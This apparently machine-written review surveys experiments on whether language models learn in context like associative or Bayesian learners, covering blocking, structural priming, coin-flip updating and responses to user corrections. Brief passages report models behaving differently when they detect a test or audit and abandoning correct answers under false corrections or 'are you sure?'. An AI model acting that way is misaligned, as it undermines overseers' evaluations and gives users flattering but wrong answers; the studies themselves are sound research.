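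Pretrained models can handle far more than seventeen lines, but they may still favour early or late positions. They may also answer 4 for any new name, a bias that can be measured by testing "rund:" in place of "misk:". If the expected score for rund is 1 point in both prompts, subtracting it changes the scores in the earlier example to 0.2 and 1.5 and raises the blocking index from 0.52 to 0.87.

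Subtracting the response to a never-presented cue from the response to an extinguished cue can create a false appearance of recovery. In some of Qiao's runs, the difference grew by up to 26.5 per cent because the response to the never-presented cue faded faster than the response to the extinguished one. Experimenters should therefore report both responses as well as the difference.

Filler pairs with outcomes of their own can also suppress the response under test, so Qiao repeated the recovery tests with blank tokens or with cues that had an outcome of zero. Most results stayed the same, but in one later check with blank filler, six one-layer DeltaNet networks showed a response 12.4 per cent above the control after strong extinction of a compound. An experimenter therefore needs to test more than one kind of filler before claiming that nothing recovers.

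Counterbalancing means that each name serves as A, B and C equally often across prompts. Misk is the test cue in both groups here, so a general preference for that name affects both. But similarity between cues weakens blocking, and the model may represent misk as more similar to velk than to tolb. With an open model, the experimenter can measure this similarity in advance. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* did this by comparing the model's internal representations of pairs of tokens, and sorted the pairs into 17 bands by similarity.

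*From Copying to Composition* (2026) goes further and generates new words and meanings for every prompt. It also illustrates another danger, that a model may copy text from the prompt. In one example, the definitions in the prompt make "wug-or-nak" the right answer, but a model that copies the closest example writes "wug-or-um". In a blocking prompt, the line "velk, misk: 4" contains "misk: 4", so a model could answer the test by copying it. Half of the compound lines above put misk first for this reason. An experimenter can also run prompts in which misk always comes first, so that "misk:" never appears before the test.

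Another check is whether the model understood the task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) tested a range of open models on the n-back task, which asks whether a letter matches the one n steps earlier. An earlier study had attributed GPT-3.5's low scores on this task to limited working memory, but Hu and Lewis found that at least part of the difficulty came from models misunderstanding the task or losing track of it. A model that follows the blocking task should answer 0 for zind and 8 for fep with gub. In the blocked prompt, it should also answer 4 for velk.

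The model may also fail to answer with a number. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats compliance with the answer format as a separate result from the psychological effect, and allows for differences between items. For blocking, this means reporting how much probability the model gives to digits before calculating the index. Repeated runs of one prompt are also weaker evidence than runs with new names, because any quirk of the names affects every repeat.

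Finally, the experimenter should run each prompt with and without written reasoning. The experimenter can separately compare prompts that do and don't ask for a prediction before each outcome, since *Contrasting associative and statistical theories of contingency judgments* found that asking people for these predictions removed blocking.

### Recognition and explicit reasoning

A language model has probably read many descriptions of blocking, including the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how such knowledge affects experiments on models. One test adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines before the participant replies. When the prompt described a routine group task, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in 120 critical trials.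 When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it did so in 83.3 per cent of critical trials. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version.

Bose also replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols. In the version that still named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell to 39.2 per cent. Naming the experiment or not, and using familiar or invented stimuli, gives four versions of a task. A blocking experiment can use the same design. The cues can be a light and a noise followed by shock, or velk and misk followed by points, and the prompt can name the blocking experiment or not. If blocking appears only when the prompt names the experiment, it would be weak evidence about how the model learns from trials.

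Invented material can also make results harder to interpret. In a test of anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate, gpt-oss-120B ignored the number when asked about a known fact but relied on it almost completely when asked about an invented quantity. Bose points out that this may be a reasonable use of the only information available. A model that answers 4 for misk may likewise have no better basis for a guess.

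Bose has not yet tested whether a wrong label would push a model towards the result the label suggests. For example, an experimenter could tell the model that the trials in a blocking experiment come from a study of some other effect. If the model's answers shifted to fit that effect, they would depend more on the label than on the trials.

A model may still detect that it is taking a test when the prompt doesn't name the experiment. Bose cites work in which reasoning models refused more requests when they perceived an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal. A list of nonsense objects looks like a test, so a second version of the design could be an ordinary maintenance log in which warning codes come before faults. If blocking appeared in only one version, the format would be a likely reason.

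Explicit causal reasoning is harder to separate from learning. In *DO LLMS SHARE HUMAN-LIKE BIASES?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models a description of two independent causes, either of which could produce the same effect. The models then estimated the probability of one cause from information about the effect and the other cause. When the effect was present, being told that the other cause was also present lowered this estimate (explaining away) by about 10 percentage points in a group of 48 students and by much more in most models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made this drop larger in many of them.

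These prompts contained no training trials. The models could discount a cause just by applying the stated rules, and they could discount misk in the same way. Replacing meaningful names with random strings does not remove this ability, since Dettki and colleagues included such versions. Asking for an immediate answer does not remove it either, because a network can do some reasoning internally before it produces the first token.

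Moving the three lines about fep and gub to the end of the training list gives a more specific test. A delta learner with separate representations for the names should give misk the same score wherever these lines appear. A model that reasons over the whole prompt can use those lines to reinterpret the earlier trials, as people do. If the late lines increase blocking, the model is doing more than updating one strength per cue. A control version should put unrelated lines in the same place.

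A model can also show the same effect as people while making very different errors. In the n-back task, the models Hou and colleagues tested, like people, responded "match" more often to lures (letters that had appeared recently but at the wrong distance) than to other non-matching letters. But the models responded "match" to 33 per cent of these ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7 per cent for people.

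### Conditioning through negative feedback

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test to a conditioning procedure in conversation. Each of its 100 conditioning items has four turns that pair a cue with an outcome, two unrelated turns, and a final turn in which the cue returns. In one type of item, a keyword comes before a tool failure, and the model should choose another tool when the keyword reappears. Only the model's first response counts, and another language model judges whether that response shows the learned behaviour.

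DeepSeek-R1 did best of the 17 models, succeeding on 69.67 per cent of these items. GPT-5 scored 64.00 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 41.67 per cent, while the five doctoral students who took the test made no errors. On average, the models succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time when a task required them to suppress a usual behaviour, and 75.0 per cent of the time when it required a new preference. The lowest score was 4 per cent, for avoiding jargon after signs that the user was confused.

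These results show that the models, all from 2025 or earlier, often failed to act on feedback a few turns later. They do not show which learning rule the models followed, because contiguity, the delta rule and retrieval by attention all predict that a cue paired with failure will come to signal failure. The benchmark describes matched controls for its priming tasks but not for its conditioning tasks, so a model that became cautious after any failure could pass some items without linking the failure to the cue. Items in which the same failures followed a different cue would test for this. The benchmark also leaves out compound cues, extinction and re-pairing.

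### Belief in causes that have no effect

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise a treatment that does nothing. In one example, 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who did not take it. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. They listed between 20 and 100 patients in each scenario and asked the model to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

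The right answer was always 0, but the average rating was 75.74 for GPT-4o mini, 40.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.07 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 4.6 per cent of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 20.5 per cent. Invented names for the diseases and treatments did not lower the ratings.

This design could distinguish between some learning rules. In the example, a contiguity learner gives the pill a strength of 40, one for each treated patient who recovered. Ridge regression gives the pill a strength of only 0.004 if the penalty is 1 and a second cue, present for every patient, represents recovery without treatment. With enough trials and a small learning rate, the delta rule also brings the pill's average strength close to 0. High ratings would fit contiguity learning, but a model that only reported how often treated patients recovered would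 also answer 40.

Carro and colleagues warn that the models may also avoid the ends of the scale. Testing scenarios in which the treatment helps or harms would show whether they do, because a model that habitually answers around 50 would give both similar ratings. The study did not test these scenarios, trial order or step-by-step reasoning. Testing trial order would be especially useful, since a delta learner should give a higher rating when the treated patients who recovered come near the end.

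### Repeated pairs of tokens

*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* used a much simpler prompt, which repeated two tokens in alternation and ended with the first. The model was correct if it predicted the second. Six open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, reached 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. When the two tokens had moderately similar internal representations, those representations became less similar as the model learned the pair.

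Two of the models later lost accuracy, Llama 2 7B starting at about 40 repetitions and Mistral 7B at about 3,000. The cause is unknown. None of the learning rules predicts this decline, since each further trial confirms the same outcome.

The prompt contained only one pair, so a model could succeed by continuing an alternating pattern without learning anything specific about the first token. Mixing several pairs would rule this out. The study also used no compound cues and never changed or removed the outcome, so its results cannot distinguish the delta rule from learning by contiguity.

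### Questions labelled as backward blocking

Some reasoning datasets use the term "backward blocking" differently. *ACRE* (2021), a visual version of the blicket task, uses it for questions that the evidence cannot settle. Learners that track only which objects and outcomes occur together fail nearly all of these questions. When *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) converted the task to text, GPT models overfitted to the backward-blocking questions in ordinary language but not in a version with symbols, so the wording affected the result. The conditioning experiment measures whether a model lowers its estimate for B after seeing A alone, and a right answer to one of these questions doesn't show that it did.

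### Reading the results together

One experiment rarely shows what kind of learner a model is, so the table combines the main designs. It assumes that each phase has the same number of trials and that the model represents each cue separately. To test whether trial order matters, the experimenter shuffles the lines of a prompt and repeats the test. Comparing forward with backward blocking is already one test of order effects.

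Each row describes an idealized learner. Trained networks can behave differently, as Qiao's softmax networks did in extinction, so a single unexpected result should not determine which row a model is matched to. A hybrid model may match no row because its layers follow different rules.

| Blocking | Backward blocking | Extinction | Re-pairing | Trial order | Supports | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
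| No | No | No change | Old and new outcomes mix | No effect | Contiguity | Delta rule, batch estimators, averaging |
| No | No | All cues fade alike | Outcomes mix, favouring the new one | Later trials count more | Contiguity with decay | Delta rule, batch estimators, equal averaging |
| No | No | Response falls with the share of unrewarded trials | Old and new outcomes mix | No effect, unless attention favours some positions | Averaging by softmax attention | Contiguity, delta rule, batch estimators |
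| Yes | No | Fast and specific to the cue | New outcome replaces old | Later trials count more | Delta rule | Contiguity, averaging, batch estimators |
| Yes, but weaker after more compound trials | No | Fast, with some fading of other cues | New outcome replaces old | Later trials count more | Delta rule with a forgetting gate | Contiguity, averaging, delta rule without forgetting |
| Yes | Yes | Fast and specific to the cue | New outcome replaces old | Later trials count more | Delta rule that updates absent cues, or a Kalman filter that allows for change | Ordinary delta rule, ridge regression |
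| Yes | Yes, equally strong | Response falls with the share of unrewarded trials | Old and new outcomes mix | No effect | Ridge regression or a fixed-strength Kalman filter | Contiguity, delta rule, averaging |
| Only when the prompt names the experiment or the model writes out its reasoning | Any result | Any result | Any result | Any result | Recognition or explicit reasoning | None of the learning rules |

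## Whether pretrained models learn more from surprising examples

Under the delta rule, an unexpected outcome changes a learner more than an expected one. This effect is easier to test than blocking in a large pretrained model, because training has given the model strong expectations and an experimenter can choose sentences that confirm or violate them. Psycholinguists had already developed a suitable experiment for people.

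### Structural priming and verb bias

English has two common ways to describe a transfer. "Alice gave Bob a book" is a double-object sentence, and "Alice gave a book to Bob" is a prepositional one. People who have just heard or read one of these forms are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even if the two sentences share no words. This effect is called structural priming, and the first sentence is called the prime and the second the target.

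Verbs differ in how often they take each form, which is called verb bias. "Give", for example, appears more often with a double object. In people, a prime has a stronger effect when its form is unusual for its verb, which psycholinguists call the inverse frequency effect. One theory of priming predicts this because it holds that people adjust their expectations in proportion to their error, and an unusual prime produces a larger error. Another theory, that a recently used structure stays active for a while, doesn't explain the effect.

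In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025) used the same effect to test language models. In one pair, the prime is "A doctor brought a chief a plate", and the target is either prepositional ("The secretary drew the card for the band") or double-object ("The secretary drew the band the card"). They calculated the model's prepositional preference for each target by dividing its probability for the prepositional version by its total probability for both versions. They measured each verb's bias in the same way, without a prime.

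Suppose the target's preference is 0.50 before the prime and the model follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1. If the verb in the prime has a prepositional bias of 0.8, a double-object prime produces an error of −0.8, and the preference falls to 0.42. If the bias is only 0.3, the preference falls to 0.47. For any bias b, the rule gives:

preference after a double-object prime = 0.5 − 0.1b

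preference after a prepositional prime = 0.5 + 0.1(1 − b)

On a graph of preference against verb bias, both lines slope down. They would be flat if only the prime's form mattered, and would slope up if the verb's own bias carried over to the target.

### Results from seven models

Zhou and colleagues built 92,400 pairs of sentences from 22 verbs, with no words shared between prime and target. In a second set, they replaced the recipient with a pronoun, as in "bought him a coffee", because pronouns are the most common recipients in double-object sentences. The table gives the slopes for the pronoun set, with an asterisk on those that differ reliably from zero (p < 0.01). The last column measures ordinary priming as the difference between the two lines at a verb bias of zero.

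| Model | Slope after prepositional prime | Slope after double-object prime | Difference between lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 | −0.007 | 0.092 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.013 | −0.026 | 0.095 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 | 0.089 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086* | 0.163 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −0.012 | −0.095* | 0.150 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059* | −0.099* | 0.178 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078* | −0.078* | 0.180 |

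All seven models showed priming, but only the four larger ones showed a reliable inverse frequency effect, and only the largest two showed it after both kinds of prime. The evidence was weaker when the recipients were nouns. After a double-object prime, the slopes for Llama 2 13B and GPT-3 were steeper than with pronouns but much less certain (p = 0.026 and 0.016). Zhou and colleagues suggest that models' learning is more like error correction for sentence types that are common in their training data, but they consider the difference between nouns and pronouns unexplained.

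The effect is modest. In GPT-3, raising the prime verb's bias from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the later prepositional preference by about 3 percentage points, while changing the form of the prime shifts it by 18. Under the simple delta rule above, the size of the slope and the difference between the lines should both equal the learning rate. In GPT-3 the slope is 0.078 and the difference is 0.180, so more than half of the priming does not appear to depend on surprise. Errors in measuring verb bias would flatten the slopes and could account for some of this gap. The two theories of human priming are compatible, and a model could likewise combine simple reuse of a structure with learning from error.

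The role of size is also uncertain. The larger models showed more priming of every kind, so part of their steeper slopes may reflect a stronger response to any prime. They also came from different families and had different training data.

### Other tests of surprise

A separate analysis by Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, supports the basic finding. A surprising prime and a verb in its less usual form each predicted stronger priming. Shared words were an even stronger predictor, and all the factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation. Jumelet and colleagues also raise a different explanation. If people adapt to surprising sentences, their writing will contain traces of this habit, and a model could learn to reproduce the pattern without correcting any errors of its own.

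The result is less clear when models write freely. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven open models complete openings such as "The student sent the". After a matching prime, double-object sentences, the rarer form, increased more in relative terms, but prepositional sentences increased more in absolute terms. The delta rule predicts a larger absolute change for the less expected form. A relative measure also favours rare forms automatically, since a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a larger relative increase than a rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

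Comparisons between verbs have a further weakness, because verbs differ in more than their bias. Ding (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* by varying surprise within otherwise identical sentences. The study used garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause.

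Ding kept the misleading start of each sentence fixed and changed only the continuation, so only the size of the surprise differed. In three of the five models tested this way, a more surprising continuation made the model less likely to make the same mistake in a later garden-path sentence. Ding had predicted an effect in these three models and none in the other two. However, in a version of the test that compared different sentences, the effect appeared in only 9 of 15 models on new material, and one other type of garden path showed no effect.

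The garden-path sentences also had an opposite effect that did not come from error correction. In 22 models, reading one made the model more likely to treat a later noun as the object of the verb before it, the same interpretation it had just abandoned. On average, this effect was 76 per cent as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really was the object, and it was larger when the model had more strongly expected an object. By replacing parts of the models' activations, Ding traced this effect mainly to the misread noun, and the error-related adaptation to the words that resolved the sentence. One sentence can therefore leave both an error-related change and a trace of what the model first expected.

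### An error signal in steering vectors

These experiments measure behaviour, but *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) uses steering vectors to look for an error signal inside Llama models. Researchers take a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, from a model's activations while it reads examples. They then add it to the activations on a new prompt to see whether it reproduces the examples' effect.

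For each combination of verb and form, they gave the model several series of matching sentences, recorded its activations at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged the activations. They then added this average at the verb of a target sentence that had no prime. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, vectors from layer 15 onwards produced ordinary priming for all 22 target verbs but not the inverse frequency effect. The lines sloped up, so a verb with a prepositional bias pushed the target towards the prepositional form.

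The researchers defined the error as the prime verb's prepositional bias minus 1 for a prepositional prime, and as the bias itself for a double-object prime. A verb with a bias of 0.8 therefore gives an error of −0.2 with a prepositional prime and 0.8 with a double-object prime. A linear formula fitted to the vectors from 21 verbs could estimate the error for the remaining verb, and in the middle layers its estimates had a correlation of up to 0.91 with the actual errors. Editing the vectors to change the estimated error also shifted the model's preferences by different amounts for different verbs, broadly as error-driven learning predicts. The edits had no effect at layer 10 and began to work at layer 15.

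The vectors therefore contain information about the error, but this doesn't show that the model computes an error and learns from it. If one linear formula can recover the verb's bias and the prime's form, another can recover the difference between them, even if the network never computes that difference. The prime's form alone determines whether the error is positive or negative, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it accounts for part of the signal. The late start of the editing effect is better evidence that the network combines bias and form, because both were already readable by about layer 10.

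The failure to reproduce the inverse frequency effect is also limited evidence against an internal error computation, because the vectors came from only one position in the sentence and the error could appear later, once the form of the sentence is certain. The model might also learn from error by changing how later layers process their input, which adding a fixed vector would not reproduce. The evidence that these models compute an error internally is therefore still mainly behavioural.

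### A Bayesian explanation

A Bayesian learner can produce an inverse frequency effect by working out what kind of writer it is reading. Finding the effect in a model's behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that the model's learning is error-driven.

Suppose a writer is equally likely to favour double objects or prepositional forms. For each of three verbs, the table shows how often each kind of writer would use a double object, and what the learner concludes after seeing one double-object sentence.

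| Verb in the prime | Writer who favours double objects | Writer who favours prepositional forms | Expected rate before the prime | Probability of the first writer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| throw | 40% | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| explain | 1% | 1% | 1% | 50% |

After a double-object sentence with "throw", the probability of the first writer is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent. With "give", it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If the two writers use the target verb "draw" with a double object 65 and 35 per cent of the time, the learner's expectation of a double object with "draw" starts at 50 per cent. It rises to 59 per cent after the "throw" sentence and 53 per cent after the "give" sentence, so the less expected prime, "throw", has three times the effect (9 percentage points compared with 3).

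A delta learner with a learning rate of 0.12 would give exactly the same two answers. Its errors are 0.75 for "throw" and 0.25 for "give", so its expectation rises by 9 and 3 percentage points. So an inverse frequency effect with these verbs could not distinguish the two learners.

"Explain" does distinguish them. A double object with this verb is very surprising, but equally so from either writer, so the Bayesian learner's expectation for "draw" stays at 50 per cent, while the delta learner's rises to 62 per cent. However, this test depends on which kinds of writer the Bayesian learner's hypotheses include. If they also included writers who were new to English, its expectations might change.

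This Bayesian learner also differs from a delta learner in more general ways. It ignores the order of the sentences, like the batch estimators described earlier, and a Bayesian learner can revise what it has learned about an absent cue. Its response to each new example also shrinks as evidence builds up, while a delta learner always corrects the same share of the error. For example, if every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at first, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The first flip then corrects a third of the error, the tenth a twelfth, and the hundredth less than 1 per cent.

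None of these differences gives a perfect test. A Bayesian learner that expects the world to change will also favour recent evidence, and each new example also shifts a simple average less as evidence grows. Zhou and colleagues used a single prime before each target, so their results cannot show how the order or amount of evidence affects learning.

### Order and the amount of evidence

Researchers have tested the effects of the order and amount of evidence with simpler material, such as coin flips and lists of digits. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. This property requires that a learner not expect the next piece of evidence to move its prediction, on average, in either direction. In the example above, a sentence with "throw" has a 25 per cent chance of raising the probability of the first writer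 to 80 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of lowering it to 40 per cent. The average, weighted by these chances, is 50 per cent, the same as the starting probability.

Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language models. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not fall with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The violations do not favour the delta rule, though, because if a delta learner's expectation is also its prediction, its expected error is zero and it should pass the same test.

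Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models change their predictions when someone reorders the examples, even if the order carries no information. They argue that the size of the resulting loss in predictive accuracy matters more. After 256 random binary digits, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only 0.020 bits worse per digit than the ideal Bayesian ones, and Qwen2.5-14B's were 0.011 bits worse. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every answer's probability above zero.

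Almost any sensible learner does well after 256 examples, so shorter lists are more informative. With four possible digits and only four examples, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over different orders, were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies. Unlike a learner that relied only on observed frequencies, the model did not rule out digits that had not yet appeared. Chlon and colleagues did not include a delta learner in the comparison.

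They also restarted the numbering of token positions at each example, without changing the text or the weights. The variance between orders fell by a factor of 21, and predictions became only slightly worse. The model still read the examples in sequence and could still have updated its expectations after each one, so the large drop suggests that most of the order effect came from position information rather than from such updating. In a control task where the first example was the important one, restarting the numbering made predictions much worse.

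Tests of the model's activations also suggested that it counts digits. Chlon and colleagues transferred the part of the activations that represented the count of digits from one prompt to another. At one layer, this moved the prediction 88 per cent of the way to the first prompt's prediction, while transferring random parts had almost no effect. Averaging and Bayesian estimation need such counts, but a delta learner needs only its current expectation.

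In ordinary use, the effect of order may be small. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions with eight examples each, changing the order typically moved the probability of the right answer by less than 2 percentage points. But when a question came with several pieces of evidence, the effect was about ten times as large for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama-3.1-8B.

Coin-flip studies disagree about the size of each update. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models update broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of their errors come from poor starting assumptions. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, and those of larger models often moved too close to 0 or 100.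 Neither exact Bayesian learning nor the delta rule predicts such extreme answers for these coins, because under both, predictions should on average approach the coin's true rate.

Success in these tasks would also not show that in-context learning is Bayesian in general. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theoretical results apply to models under specific assumptions, not to every prompt in ordinary language.

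### Inferring structure and copying

A model may use more than one method at once. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of words produced by random walks. In each walk, 16 unrelated words were arranged in a grid or a ring, and every step moved to a neighbouring word. The model had to predict a possible next word. It could infer the layout, or it could use induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier use of the current word and copy what followed it.

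When the prompt mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words, the model's activations contained both layouts in separate dimensions. The researchers argue that copying alone would have blended them. Replacing late-layer activations from one type of walk with those from the other almost completely transferred the model's preference between layouts. It also raised the scores of neighbouring pairs that had not appeared in the prompt receiving the new activations. But those pairs may have appeared in the prompt that supplied the activations, so copying could still explain this result.

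If the model was learning the layout, its activations for neighbouring words should have become closer together as the prompt grew. But on one measure, where a lower score means closer neighbours, the score rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying probably work together.

The same combination could explain the priming results without error correction. Copying would make a model repeat the form it had just read, whether or not it was expected, and inference about the writer would add a larger change when the form was surprising and informative. An experiment could test this with a list of eight primes, one surprising. If moving the surprising prime from the start to the end strengthened its effect much more than moving an ordinary one did, the delta rule would become more plausible. If the difference disappeared when the position numbers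 restarted at each sentence, position information would be the more likely cause.

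## How models respond to user corrections

A priming sentence gives a model evidence about how someone writes. A user's correction also signals that the model made a mistake, and it comes from the person the model is supposed to help. The learning rules predict how the model's confidence, an existing explanation, and a change of conversation will affect its response.

### Confidence before a correction

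If a model chooses one of two possible answers and the user says the other is right, the delta rule treats the correction as an outcome of 0 for the model's answer. The error is therefore as large as the model's confidence in that answer. At a fixed learning rate of 0.3, the model's confidence falls most when it was nearly certain.

A Bayesian learner weighs a user's correction against its prior belief. If the user is right 80 per cent of the time, the correction is four times as likely when the learner's answer is wrong as when it is right, so the learner divides the odds that its answer is right by four.

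| Confidence before | After, delta rule | Fall | After, Bayes' rule | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.420 | 0.180 | 0.273 | 0.327 |
| 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.285 | 0.826 | 0.124 |
| 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.961 | 0.029 |

Counting how often a model switches answers is a poor way to distinguish these rules, because both learners abandon an answer they gave a probability of 0.60 and keep one they gave 0.95. Measuring how much the probability changes does distinguish them.

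*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests how a language model responds to agreement and disagreement. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They then told it that another language model, which they had invented, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one, and gave that model's accuracy as between 50 and 100 per cent. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

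When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal Bayesian observer's. Supporting advice changed it only 1.095 times as much.

A delta rule can produce this kind of imbalance. If an observer starts with a confidence of 0.9 and the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, a Bayesian observer's confidence falls by 0.208 after opposing advice and rises by 0.073 after supporting advice. With a delta rule and a learning rate of 0.6, it falls by 0.54 and rises by 0.06, which are 2.6 and 0.8 times the Bayesian changes.

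But a delta learner with that rate would give up every answer, since even complete certainty would drop to 0.4, whereas Gemma kept many of its confident answers. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 50, 60 or 70 per cent, Gemma switched less than half the time once its confidence passed 0.77, 0.92 or 0.96 respectively. A delta learner would match those thresholds only if its rate rose with the adviser's accuracy, from about 0.35 to 0.46 and then 0.48. A Bayesian observer would have switched only when its confidence was below 0.50, 0.60 or 0.70, so Gemma needed much more confidence to keep an answer than Bayes' rule requires.

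The results count against both a fixed-rate delta rule and exact Bayesian updating. They do not rule out a delta rule whose rate depends on the source, because Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma only with the Bayesian observer.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) uses a measure that would allow a sharper test. It is the log probability of the true answer minus the log probability of the false one, taken before and after someone pushes the false answer. Under Bayes' rule, a given source should shift this margin by the same amount wherever it starts, 1.39 in every row of the table. Under the delta rule, the shift grows with the model's starting confidence, from 0.73 at a confidence of 0.60 to 2.26 at 0.95. Plotting the shift against the starting margin would show which pattern a model follows.

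Models can change confident answers even when a user's correction contains no new information. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Laban et al., 2026) found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) used a similar objection with newer models, and found that Alibaba's Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 per cent confidence.

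### The model's own earlier answer

In an ordinary chat the model's first answer stays visible, and this makes the model less likely to change it. In the latitude experiment, Gemma switched after opposing advice 85.0 per cent of the time when its answer was hidden and 39.2 per cent when it was visible. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence when the adviser gave no answer. A Bayesian observer should not react this way, because its own earlier answer contains no new evidence.

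Simple copying does not explain the effect either. The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to a different language model. Gemma then switched 33.2 per cent of the time when it saw the answer and 31.3 per cent when it did not. They also planted wrong answers in a task of identifying which of two numbers was even. Gemma changed the planted answers 74.5 per cent of the time, but changed its own, correct answers only 8.8 per cent of the time.

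Copying seems to matter more in small models that operate software tools. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that after a tool call failed and returned an error message, all six models tested became more likely to write the same call again. Their most probable output repeated the failed call exactly on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of this effect came from the call's presence in the transcript, and the error message had little influence. The delta rule instead predicts that a failure should make the call less likely. A user who quotes a wrong answer while correcting it might cause the same problem, although this experiment did not test corrections in conversation.

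### Corrections that name a new cause

Blocking implies that people will find it hard to teach a model about a second cause of a failure when the first already explains it. Suppose a user is investigating a nightly backup that failed on four nights when the disk was full. On the fifth night, the disk is full again, a new antivirus program is running, and the backup fails.

At a learning rate of 0.3, the full disk has a strength of 0.76 after four nights. The error on the fifth failure is therefore 0.24, and the antivirus program gains only 0.07 in strength, compared with 0.30 without the earlier nights. A better example would be a night when the antivirus program was running, the disk had space and the backup still failed. The delta learner would predict no failure from the disk, so the program would gain the full 0.30.

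The prediction is weaker if the user says outright that the antivirus program caused the failure, because that statement is itself evidence, and blocking concerns only what the model infers from the failure. A model could also discount the program by reasoning about causes. Dettki and colleagues found that models discount one cause when they learn that another was present.

No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction with user corrections. The closest evidence comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), in which simulated users replied to answers containing a planted error. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error in 90.9 per cent of cases when the reply named the problem without giving the solution, 84.9 per cent when it said only that the answer was wrong, and 81.7 per cent without feedback. Naming a problem therefore helps when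 nothing else explains it. To test for blocking, an experimenter would compare this benefit in conversations that already explain the problem sufficiently with the benefit in equally long conversations that explain some other failure.

### Whether the old answer returns

A model would show the equivalent of renewal if it accepted a user's correction in one part of a conversation and went back to its old answer in another. Recent experiments have used false corrections, so the old answer is the right one.

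Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, first checked that a model could answer a question correctly in two different wordings. They then contradicted it up to four times, with increasing insistence, until it adopted a particular false answer. They saved the conversation at that point and continued it in several ways, each ending with the same question. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 46 cases.

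| What remained before the final question | Right answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 |
| The question and the model's original right answer | 32 |
| The question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The difference between the full and neutral histories was very unlikely to be chance. The Qwen and DeepSeek models did not show it reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. Some had little room to improve. In an earlier run, Qwen 3.5 4B was already right in 27 of 31 cases with the full history. Six larger models accessed through online services gave 79 right answers out of 87 with the history and 75 without it. The size of the effect in Llama is also uncertain, since the earlier run produced only 7 right answers out of 46 with the full history.

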